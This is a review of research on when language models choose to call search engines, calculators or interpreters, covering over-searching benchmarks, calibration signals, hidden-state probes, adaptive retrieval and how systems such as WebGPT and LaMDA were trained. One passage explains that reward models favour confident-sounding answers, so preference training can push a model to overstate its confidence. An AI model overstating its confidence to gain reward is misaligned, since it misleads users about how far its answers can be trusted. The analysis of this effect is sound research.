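Small models sometimes say they will search and then don't. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote that it needed to look up the director of the film *The Great Silence*, made no call, and answered from memory with Sergio Leone instead of the correct director, Sergio Corbucci. The paper examined 66 errors and attributed 33 at least partly to false memories or to distrust of what the search returned. It also found that small models often break the required format for a tool call, so some apparent decisions to answer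 from memory may be failed attempts to search.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

Over-searching is easiest to identify on questions that no search can answer. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built OverSearchQA, a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or omit a detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject.

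Nine models answered the set with and without a search engine over Wikipedia. With search, their average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Xie and colleagues report these changes relative to the starting values, as a 24.0 percent gain and a 12.8 percent loss.

Most of the loss in abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that correctly abstained on 60.8 percent of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5 percent with it. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. The individual results without search average 53.6 percent, not the 54.7 that the paper reports. An automated grader classified which responses were abstentions, and it agreed with a human on 84 of 100. For most of these models,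 search slightly reduced correct abstention and considerably improved answering.

The retrieved text helps explain the harm. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. Six models abstained on just 16 to 20 percent of the questions when all the documents appeared to support an answer, but on at least 89 percent when all the documents indicated that there was none. Web pages mostly record what people know, so a search for something unknowable tends to return related facts that look like partial answers.

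Instructions made a larger difference than search did. Telling the six models that they could abstain raised their correct abstentions from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones in the same conversation, but a run of unanswerable questions had no such effect.

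### Measuring the cost of extra searches

To combine accuracy and expense, Xie and colleagues use tokens per correctness, or TPC. For each question $q$, let $g_q$ be the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches it makes. Then

$$\mathrm{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

TPC is the number of tokens a model uses per correct response, and a correct abstention counts as a correct response. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens per question, reads 2,000, which count as 500, and searches once, which counts as another 500. The total is 1,200 tokens per question. If 60 percent of its responses are correct, its TPC is 1,200 / 0.6 = 2,000. On OverSearchQA, adding search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765.

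Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 tokens, which greatly understates the cost of searching relative to writing at the prices they base this weight on. At $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. GPT-4o-mini made 0.83 searches per correct response, so correcting the weight would add at least 6,500 tokens to its published TPC of 828.

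The researchers also varied the number of searches allowed to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its overall accuracy was 57.4 percent with no searches, 59.9 percent with one and 60.9 percent with up to three. It then stayed roughly level, ending at 60.1 percent with up to 19. TPC rose throughout, from 722 with no searches to 4,661 with up to three and 9,120 with up to 19. The first few searches produced nearly all the gain in accuracy, but the later ones added about half of the final TPC. These TPC figures are doubtful, because o4-mini's TPC in the paper's main comparison is only 1,020 with up to 10 searches.

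TPC can also rise for reasons unrelated to the decision to search. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its TPC from 517 to 1,492. Reasoning models write many more tokens at high effort, so the increase could come from longer reasoning with no additional searches. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and correct abstentions fell by 1.2 points, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

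Xie and colleagues conclude that models search more when search results are bad. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages multiplied the average TPC of six models by 3.6 and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.3 points. The conclusion is plausible, but TPC counts every token the model reads, so some of the increase may have come from web pages being longer than Wikipedia passages.

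To measure unnecessary searching more directly, the researchers took each correct response, removed its searches one by one from the end, and had the model answer with what remained. The six models had made an average of 0.62 searches per correct response when 0.36 would have been enough. They therefore searched 70 percent more than necessary, or about one extra search for every four correct responses. The method gives each model several chances to be right, so a lucky guess after fewer searches makes the later ones look unnecessary. It also leaves out wrong answers, where under-searching would show up.

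### Calling a calculator on easy problems

Tests are cleaner in mathematics, because a program can check the answers exactly. Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in GSM8K, a standard test, with a Python interpreter as the tool. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the interpreter. Problems it got right at least half the time counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. The model then tried the problems again with the interpreter available.

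| Models | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Change in accuracy, simple | Change in accuracy, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six used through an API, such as GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −6.8 points | +29.6 points |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | −3.3 points | +10.8 points |
| Six open general-purpose models | 0.86 | 0.93 | −14.5 points | +1.5 points |

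The models called the interpreter almost as often on problems they could already solve as on problems they couldn't. Most of the loss in the last row comes from two Llama models, which lost 28 and 49 points on simple problems, while the four Qwen models lost between 1 and 5. In the API results, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed most attempts on 959 of the 1,319 problems, compared with 227 for the far weaker Llama 3.2 3B, which suggests a fault in running or grading Haiku's answers.

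The API models adjusted their number of calls more on harder problems. On questions from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Gemini 3 averaged 1.92 calls on simple problems and 3.76 on complex ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.12 and 5.50. These figures come from at most 60 problems per model.

Models also call tools that are irrelevant to the request. Zeng and colleagues report that on a test where every available tool was irrelevant, leading models still made a call 19.8 percent of the time, and open models 37.5 percent.

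*To Call or Not to Call* includes an even simpler case, 1,000 multiplications with an exact calculator. GPT-5.5 got 99 percent right unaided and called the calculator on 66 percent of them. Gemma 3 27B got 42 percent right unaided and called it every time. The calculator was free and ran locally, so the extra calls wasted little besides time and tokens. On a harder set, squaring numbers with up to 40 digits, Mistral skipped 305 of the 656 calls that would have corrected its answer and made 204 that didn't help.

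### Regression to the mean

Sorting problems by a model's score without the tool can make tools seem to harm easy problems and help hard ones. Suppose a model has exactly a 50 percent chance on every problem. In eight attempts at each, it will do better on some problems and worse on others by luck. The problems it gets right at least four times, labeled "simple," will average 61 percent, and the rest, labeled "complex," will average 31 percent. If the model tries again with a tool that does nothing, both groups will average about 50 percent. The tool will seem to have lowered scores on the simple problems by 11 points and raised them on the complex ones by 19.

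This effect, called regression to the mean, cancels out when the two groups are combined, because the luck that raised one group's score lowered the other's. Zeng and colleagues list the group sizes for 15 of their models, which is enough to calculate each model's accuracy over all GSM8K problems. Having the interpreter lowered accuracy for 13 of the 15. GPT-5.2 fell from 95.3 to 91.5 percent, Gemini 3 from 85.2 to 83.0 and DeepSeek-R1 from 85.5 to 76.0. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, whose results look faulty, and SimpleTIR-7B, a model trained to use tools, which gained 10 points.

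The overall loss is therefore real, though regression to the mean may explain some of the smaller gains on complex problems. Qwen3-8B's gain of 2.2 points, for example, was measured on only 45 complex problems and could easily be due to luck. The losses on simple problems are much less likely to be due to luck because those groups are large. If luck had lowered GPT-5.2's score on its 59 complex problems by 10 points, it would have raised the score on its 1,260 simple ones by less than half a point.

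It is less clear that the calls caused the loss. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per simple problem, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 4.3 points. If the calls alone caused that drop, more than 40 percent of them must have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The longer prompt that describes the tool, or a different answer format, could have caused some of the loss even when the model made no call.

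The same caution applies to the entity task, where search moved 48 of the 150 best-described entities to a lower band. Those entities started in the top band, so they could only stay there or fall. The averages over all 500 entities involve no sorting into bands, and they show that searching clearly helped every model except GPT-5.5.

### Calls and knowledge over 1,024 attempts

In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each GSM8K and AIME problem 1,024 times without the interpreter. This greatly reduced the role of luck, because chance usually moves a success rate measured over that many attempts by less than two percentage points. They sorted the problems into 11 bins by success rate and counted the calls each model made when it had the interpreter.

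If the models called in proportion to their need, calls would fall steadily as the success rate rose. The counts stayed roughly level instead. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90 percent of the time without help, and having the tool made it less accurate once its unaided success rate passed about 80 percent. (The same model made only 0.56 calls per simple problem in the eight-attempt test, so its level of tool use evidently depends on the set-up.)

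At the other end, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they solved less than 20 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly treated these problems as already solved. But a model without a workable approach to a competition problem may have nothing useful to compute, so some of these cases may not be under-calling. Consistent with this, the largest gains for Qwen3-8B came on problems it already solved 20 to 40 percent of the time. The hardest bins also contain few problems, since most of GSM8K is easy for these models.

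These results with an interpreter apply only partly to search. A word problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model can often reason carefully instead of calling the tool, and a needless call may serve as a check on its arithmetic. But a model can't work out yesterday's cup final score by reasoning. A search can also return false or irrelevant text, while an interpreter runs the model's code exactly as written.

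## Whether a model can tell that it needs help

A model can call a tool at a sensible overall rate but on the wrong questions. To check for this, researchers can run the model on each question many times without the tool and record how often it is wrong. They then group the questions by this error rate, run the model again with the tool available, and plot how often it calls the tool in each group. If its call decisions are calibrated, the line rises with the error rate. A flat line means that its calls are unrelated to how much it needs the tool.

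The table shows invented numbers for two imaginary models. Each group has 100 questions, and both models answer correctly 90 percent of the time when they call the tool.

| Error rate without the tool | Effect of a call on accuracy | Model A's call rate | Model B's call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 points | 5% | 50% |
| 25% | +15 points | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | +40 points | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | +65 points | 75% | 50% |
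| 95% | +85 points | 95% | 50% |

Both models make 250 calls. If the calls are spread at random within each group, A gains 153 correct answers and B gains 100. B calls too often on the easiest questions, where its 50 calls lower accuracy, and too rarely on the hardest, where it skips 50 calls that would nearly always have helped.

A's call rate exactly matches its error rate, which isn't necessarily the best policy. If the penalty for a call is a tenth of the value of a correct answer, the model should call on every question outside the easiest group, which would gain 205 correct answers from 400 calls. Matching the error rate would be ideal only if A could predict exactly which questions it would miss and called only on those.

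*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, $O = \alpha\beta$, where α is the share of questions a model can answer without tools and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. Model A scores 0.14 and model B scores 0.25. A model that never calls a tool scores zero, the best possible score, however many questions it gets wrong, so the measure does not capture under-calling.

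Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a signal of need before setting a threshold for calling a tool. The AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher for a random question the model gets wrong than for a random question it gets right, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A signal that gave the exact error rate for each row of the table would have an AUROC of only 0.87, because it would have the same value for every question in a row, whether or not the model got it right. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a model could rank its questions perfectly and still call a tool for all of them.

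### Signals of uncertainty

The simplest signal is the model's own answer when a developer asks how sure it is or whether it needs help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, small changes in the wording of this question noticeably changed the answers. Models also differ in whether they act on what they report. GPT-OSS-120B mostly made tool calls when it had said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes made them after saying it didn't.

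Token probabilities can be used to estimate a model's uncertainty without asking it an extra question. At each position, the entropy $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens $v$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. A method can average the entropy over the whole answer or take the highest value. Entropy also rises when a model is sure of a fact but could word it in several ways, so some methods give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

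A developer can also have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers agree. This handles differences in wording better, but the extra answers cost money, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Hidden states are the numbers a network computes internally as it reads the prompt. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether the model is about to fail. The probe adds almost no running time, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known outcomes.

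### When2Tool and the limits of instructions

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compares several of these signals on When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments with working tools. Fifteen have single-step tasks, and three have tasks with three steps, each depending on the one before. The tasks test whether a model can do a calculation, whether it knows a fact, and whether it can follow a long procedure without mistakes, such as tracing a computer program. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The hard factual tasks ask about invented people and events, so no model could know the answers. Without tools, six open models solved an average of 69 percent of the easy tasks, 54 percent of the medium ones and 16 percent of the hard ones.

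With tools and no special instructions, most of the models averaged about one call per task or more. Telling them to use tools "only if necessary" removed just 0.06 calls per task. A stronger prompt, which described tools as expensive, discouraged useful calls along with useless ones. It removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points on the easy tasks and 11.1 on the hard ones. For each call removed, accuracy fell nearly three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

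The two Llama models were exceptions. The same prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's calls from 4,377 to 3,431 over 2,250 tasks and raised its accuracy by a percentage point. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool made the Qwen models somewhat more selective, but the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

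### Reading the decision from hidden states

The researchers then trained a probe for each model. They had the model attempt 900 tasks without tools and labelled each task by whether the model failed. The probe received the hidden states from every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and learned one weight for each number in those states. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. With only 90 training tasks, it was above 0.81 for every model.

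Probe&Prefill uses the probe's prediction to write the opening of the model's reply. If the predicted chance of failure is below a threshold, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite. At a threshold of 0.5, this method reduced tool calls by an average of 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 points.

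Probe&Prefill reduced Qwen3-14B's tool calls with less loss of accuracy than instructions did. By default, the model made 2,211 calls and got 93.7 percent of the tasks right. With Probe&Prefill, it made 1,227 calls and got 92.4 percent right. The prompt about expensive tools reduced calls to 1,020, but accuracy fell to 77.3 percent. When the model reasoned first under that prompt, it made 1,034 calls and got 85.5 percent right.

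Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. The larger model's accuracy stayed between 88.4 and 89.2 percent and its calls barely changed as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.9, so its gain cannot come from better choices. It responded in much the same way to either of the two sentences, so the gain may have come from having any such opening.

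The researchers also used other signals to choose the opening sentence for Qwen3-4B. The table shows accuracy at three levels of tool use, with calls per task in brackets.

| Signal | More calls | Fewer calls | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "no" when asked if it can manage alone | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| Probability that the reply opens with a tool call | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) |
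| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 89.5% (1.03) | 89.5% (1.03) | 82.4% (0.52) |
| Probe of hidden states | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) |

At similar numbers of calls, the probe gave the highest accuracy. Stated confidence scored a point higher in the middle column, but with nearly twice as many calls. Stated confidence was also hard to use because the model gave many tasks the same score, so several cutoffs produced identical behaviour. However, the comparison favours the probe because only the probe was trained on 900 labelled tasks of the same kinds as those in the test.

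### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

A probe could predict failure without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Multiplying two trillion-scale numbers looks harder than adding 20 and 20, so a probe that had only learned to recognise long numbers would often be right. For Qwen3-14B, predicting failure from only a task's difficulty level (easy, medium or hard) would give an AUROC of roughly 0.78, based on the model's accuracy at each level.

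The probe does better than that, and it also works when all the tasks come from the same difficulty level, where its AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 across the six models. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.96 on easy tasks, 0.91 on medium ones and 0.94 on hard ones. The probe must therefore be detecting more than the benchmark's difficulty labels.

But each level pools 15 different types of task. The easy tasks include naming the capital of France and computing the MD5 hash of "hello", a 32-character string that a program derives from the word. A model might get nearly all the capitals right and nearly all the hashes wrong. A probe that recognised hash tasks would then separate successes from failures without detecting whether the model knew the answer to a particular question. An AUROC within a single task type at a single level would be a much better test of whether the probe detects this, but the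 paper does not report one.

The researchers trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 84.8 percent with the original probe and 82.2 percent with the difficulty probe. This suggests that training a probe on a model's own failures helps, although the difficulty probe was trained on 600 tasks instead of 900, with none of medium difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out surface cues.

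Ordinary factual questions provide a harder test because they look more alike. Without retraining, the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B fell to an AUROC of between 0.67 and 0.80 on six standard sets of such questions. These scores are still well above chance, so the signal is not confined to the benchmark's task types, but it could still partly reflect how obscure the names in a question look.

On questions that require combining two facts, a drop in searches is weaker evidence that the model knows when it needs help. On 250 such questions from HotpotQA, the best probe setting cut searches from 802 to 404, and accuracy rose from 26.0 to 28.8 percent. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches further, to 367, with no change in accuracy. The model had been averaging more than three searches per question, so it could make fewer without knowing which questions needed them.

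Whether the probe detects self-knowledge or visible difficulty may not matter to a developer whose users ask the same kinds of questions as the training set, but it matters more when the questions change. The paper's title also goes beyond the evidence by implying that the models know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. A probe shows that a trained classifier can extract the information from the hidden states, but the model may have no way of using it.

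### Estimating need and utility

*To Call or Not to Call* trained similar classifiers on less artificial questions. Its latent need estimator is a small neural network that takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token and predicts whether the model will fall short without the tool. A latent utility estimator takes the same kind of hidden state and predicts whether a call will improve the result. For one version of the utility estimator, the prompt also included a description of the tool. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over six open models.

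| Search task | Need | Utility | Utility, with tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs about entities | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Real user requests | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

These figures are far below the 0.89 to 0.96 on When2Tool. Some of the gap may come from the method, since the estimators read only one layer and the labels for the first two tasks came from a language model's imperfect grading. But one would also expect a gap if much of the When2Tool result came from telling different types of task apart. The averages also hide wide variation between models. On the short factual questions, the need estimator reached 0.88 for one Qwen model and 0.50, or chance, for Gemma 3 27B.

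Utility was harder to predict than need because it also depends on the search results, which don't exist yet when the estimator reads the hidden state. A general description of the search tool gives no information about those results, which may be why adding it didn't help. The utility labels are also noisier, since each depends on two scored answers instead of one. The gap almost disappears on the short factual questions, where search usually corrects a wrong answer, so need is a good guide to utility.

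The researchers used the need estimator to allocate a limited number of searches. With searches for 40 percent of the entities, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 0.78 when the estimator chose them and 0.74 when the model did. Using the estimator's choices also raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71, but left GPT-OSS-120B's at 0.72. These comparisons favor the estimator because it ranked all the entities before choosing, while the models had to use their searches in the order the entities arrived. Qwen3-30B-Instruct would have searched for 95 percent of the entities, so it ran out of searches shortly after the first 40 percent of the list.

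Detecting need can make results worse when using the tool hurts performance. Forced searching had lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on real user requests. The need estimator still had the model search on 68 percent of them, and the model scored 0.50, compared with 0.57 when it decided for itself. On word problems with large numbers, the estimator raised Mistral's calculator use from 5 to 43 percent and lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The estimator may have identified problems that Mistral could not solve alone, but Mistral did even worse on them with the calculator.

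### Retrieval triggered by uncertainty

Researchers used signals like these to trigger retrieval before assistants commonly chose their own tool calls. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) retrieved text only for questions about less popular subjects, because models are less likely to have memorised facts about them. FLARE, also from 2023, uses the model's own token probabilities instead of a feature of the question. The model starts answering, and when a token's probability falls below a threshold, FLARE retrieves text and has the model rewrite that part of the answer before continuing.

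Later methods were more elaborate. DRAGIN ignores common words such as "the" when it looks for uncertain tokens, and uses the model's attention weights to write a better query. Rowen checks whether answers agree across English and Chinese or across different models. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods with 27 plain uncertainty estimates, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For the plain estimates, the model first answered from memory, then a classifier used the uncertainty score to decide whether to retrieve Wikipedia passages once and have the model answer again.

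The table gives accuracy, with retrievals per question in brackets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly need one fact per question, while 2WikiMultiHopQA requires several.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 42.4% (2.85) |
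| DRAGIN | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| Average token entropy | 49.8% (0.88) | 65.0% (0.30) | 37.8% (0.93) |
| Agreement among samples | 51.2% (0.58) | 64.6% (0.22) | 37.6% (0.97) |

Using agreement among samples to decide when to retrieve worked well on the simpler questions. On TriviaQA, where retrieving every time did more harm than good, this method retrieved for 22 percent of the questions and scored 3.6 points higher than constant retrieval. With 500 questions per set, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the reduction in retrieval is too large to explain that way.

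On the multi-step questions, both plain estimates triggered retrieval nearly every time, and accuracy was almost the same as when retrieving every time. FLARE and DRAGIN did much better, apparently because they retrieved about three times per question. DRAGIN's AUROC for telling whether the model could answer from memory was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.63 for agreement among samples and 0.68 for average entropy. A method can therefore answer more questions correctly while being worse at recognising when the model needs help.

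Methods that read hidden states had mixed results. SeaKR, which measures uncertainty from them, reached 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Rowen made between 29 and 80 model calls per question and never did better than about chance. The plain estimates are counted as using at most two model calls per question, though that count seems to treat a whole batch of sampled answers as one call. The reduction in computation is clearer for entropy, which needs only one answer.

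Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained each classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4 percent, but the classifiers became worse at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval, and they tended to trigger retrieval more often. A threshold that suits trivia may trigger too many searches on other questions, so developers would need to recheck it when the questions change.

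### How preference training affects confidence

A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves.

This effect on token probabilities follows from the objective for preference training. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and the first is right 60 percent of the time. Its probabilities are then calibrated. If a reward model scores the first answer 0.2 points higher and τ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55. The model now gives the first answer 99 percent of the time, but that answer is still right only 60 percent of the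 time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this argument in general form and notes that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1.

Stated confidence can also be inaccurate because, as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out, preference training includes no term that rewards accurate confidence. A proper scoring rule would supply one. For example, if a model states confidence $r$ and loses $(1-r)^2$ when right and $r^2$ when wrong, it does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. A reward learned from comparisons has no such penalty, so if it rises with stated confidence, the model does best by overstating its confidence.

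Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confidence. They took pairs of identical responses and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident version, even when both were copies of a response that the original data marked as worse.

It is less clear that this bias harms the trained model. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On grade-school word problems with written reasoning, it fell from 44 to 26 points as accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent. A model that always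 claims to be nearly certain becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. For Mistral 7B answering directly, the error rose on five of six question sets, but by less than two points each time.

In ordinary RLHF, the training prompts did not ask the model to state its confidence, so the reward model had little chance to reward it for sounding sure. In another version, the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama's calibration error was then higher than before RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. This is better evidence that the reward model's bias toward confident answers worsens calibration when training prompts ask for confidence.

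The researchers tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts the reward during training, so that stating high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above a running average. With the second method, Llama's calibration error on a set of common-sense questions was 5 points, compared with 17 after ordinary RLHF, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.58 in both cases. This means its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy on average, but was no better at showing which answers were wrong.

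Poor calibration can have causes other than human taste. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data in three ways and found that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. The DPO pairs were built without human votes, using the correct label as the chosen response and a random wrong label or, for open questions, an empty string as the rejected one. Training that only widens the gap between two responses can therefore damage calibration even when the chosen response is always correct.

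How training affects tool use depends on how it distorts the model's confidence. Suppose a system searches whenever the model's confidence is below 80 percent, and training raises every confidence level above 90. The system will stop searching, but a higher threshold will fix this if the model is still less confident on the questions it gets wrong. No threshold can help if confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. After RLHF with confidence requests, Llama's stated confidence was no better than chance at making this distinction (AUROC 0.50) on grade-school word problems it answered without written reasoning. It got only about 10 percent of them right.

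## How human demonstrations and votes teach a model to search

Preference training can change how often a model searches, but only if raters see answers made both with and without a search. If both answers came from searches, a vote between them can't teach the model to skip searching. Most early systems that learned from people never had them compare an answer made with a search to one made without.

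Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser in *WebGPT* (2021). A month later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot that drafts a reply and then looks up its own claims. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs each answer with a quotation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, another DeepMind system, which can reply with or without evidence from the web. At Meta, Xu, Ung and colleagues collected complaints and corrections from people chatting with bots for *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). A companion paper, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), used that feedback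 in a public chatbot.

| System | What decided whether to search | Did people label the need for a lookup? | Did people write queries? | Did people compare finished answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Nothing: every question went to the browser | No | Yes | Yes |
| LaMDA | The model, after drafting a reply | Yes, claim by claim | Yes | No |
| GopherCite | Nothing: every question went to Google | No | No | Yes |
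| Xu and colleagues' chatbots | The existing chatbots | No | Yes, as corrections | No, they rated single replies |
| BlenderBot 3 | A separate step in the model | No, researchers inferred it from other data | Yes | No |
| Sparrow | Usually a reward model, after the search | Yes, but only for evaluation | No | Yes |

### WebGPT and GopherCite always searched

WebGPT's browser showed web pages as plain text, and the model wrote one command at a time to query Bing, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or stop. It could write an answer only after quoting at least one passage, so it could not answer from memory, but it still had to choose what to search for and when to stop. It could also skip a question by marking it as nonsensical or controversial.

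Contractors demonstrated these choices by using the same browser to answer about 6,200 questions, nearly all from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI then trained the model to reproduce their commands, including their search queries. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours.

The contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, which took about 10 minutes per pair, or 3,600 hours in total. They rated the sources, marked which claims had support and then judged which answer was more useful overall. OpenAI trained the reward model on the final judgment alone, so that one judgment had to reflect the quality of the queries, the choice of pages and the writing. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't make it noticeably more accurate.

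In reinforcement learning, the reward model scored each attempt only at the end. The researchers found that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in these scores than browsing did, although browsing took many more steps. To use the data more efficiently, they had the model write 15 more answers from the quotes it collected in each browsing session, which gave it far more practice at writing answers than at searching.

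The votes improved the answers. When the reward model picked the best of 64 attempts, people preferred the result to a single attempt by the imitation-trained model 68 percent of the time, and to the contractors' own answers 56 percent of the time. They preferred answers from reinforcement learning alone to the imitation-trained model's answers 58 percent of the time. These comparisons did not measure whether the questions needed a search.

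The instructions to the contractors would have favoured searching even if the model could have answered from memory. Contractors had to weigh unsupported information first, and a claim counted as supported only if it was common knowledge or had a reliable source, so a correct but little-known fact recalled from memory would have counted against an answer. They did not have to research the facts themselves, since that would have been slow and subjective. Nakano and colleagues warn that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that look convincing instead of a fair sample of the evidence.

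GopherCite made even fewer search decisions. It sent the user's question to Google word for word, so nobody wrote queries for it. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, then read the pages and wrote answers with exact quotations. Raters compared these answers in pairs and marked whether each one was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to show it was true. The reward model learned from 33,242 such pairs. Like the raters, it had access to the quotation but not the rest of the page.

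These votes did teach GopherCite when to abstain. The system replied "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold. On a set of factual questions, raters found 80 percent of its answers plausible and supported when it answered every question. That figure rose to more than 90 percent when it answered only the 70 percent of questions with the highest scores. On ELI5 questions, it rose from 67 to more than 80 percent.

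A reward model trained on votes can evidently detect some useless search results, but a plausible answer with a supporting quotation can still be false. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on the same test, but it nearly always attempted an answer. GPT-3, when given a prompt that encouraged caution, answered "I have no comment" to 49 percent of the questions. In one case, WebGPT quoted an unreliable page and so reported that thinking about a wish can make it come true.

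### People judging which claims need a source

LaMDA could choose whether to search. It first drafted a reply from memory, then generated a second output from the conversation and the draft. If that output began with a code for the toolset, the rest went to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and each tried to process it. If it began with a word addressing the user, the rest was the reply. It repeated this step after each search, up to a set limit. The first word therefore determined whether to call the tools, but not which one to use.

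Google's crowdworkers taught LaMDA when to search by correcting its statements. For each statement, a worker checked whether it made a claim that might need an outside source, whether the claim was about something other than the model's invented persona, and whether it went beyond common sense. If all three were true, the worker searched for evidence and could rewrite the statement to match it. Otherwise, the worker marked the statement as good. The model learned from about 40,000 such conversation turns, without votes between competing answers.

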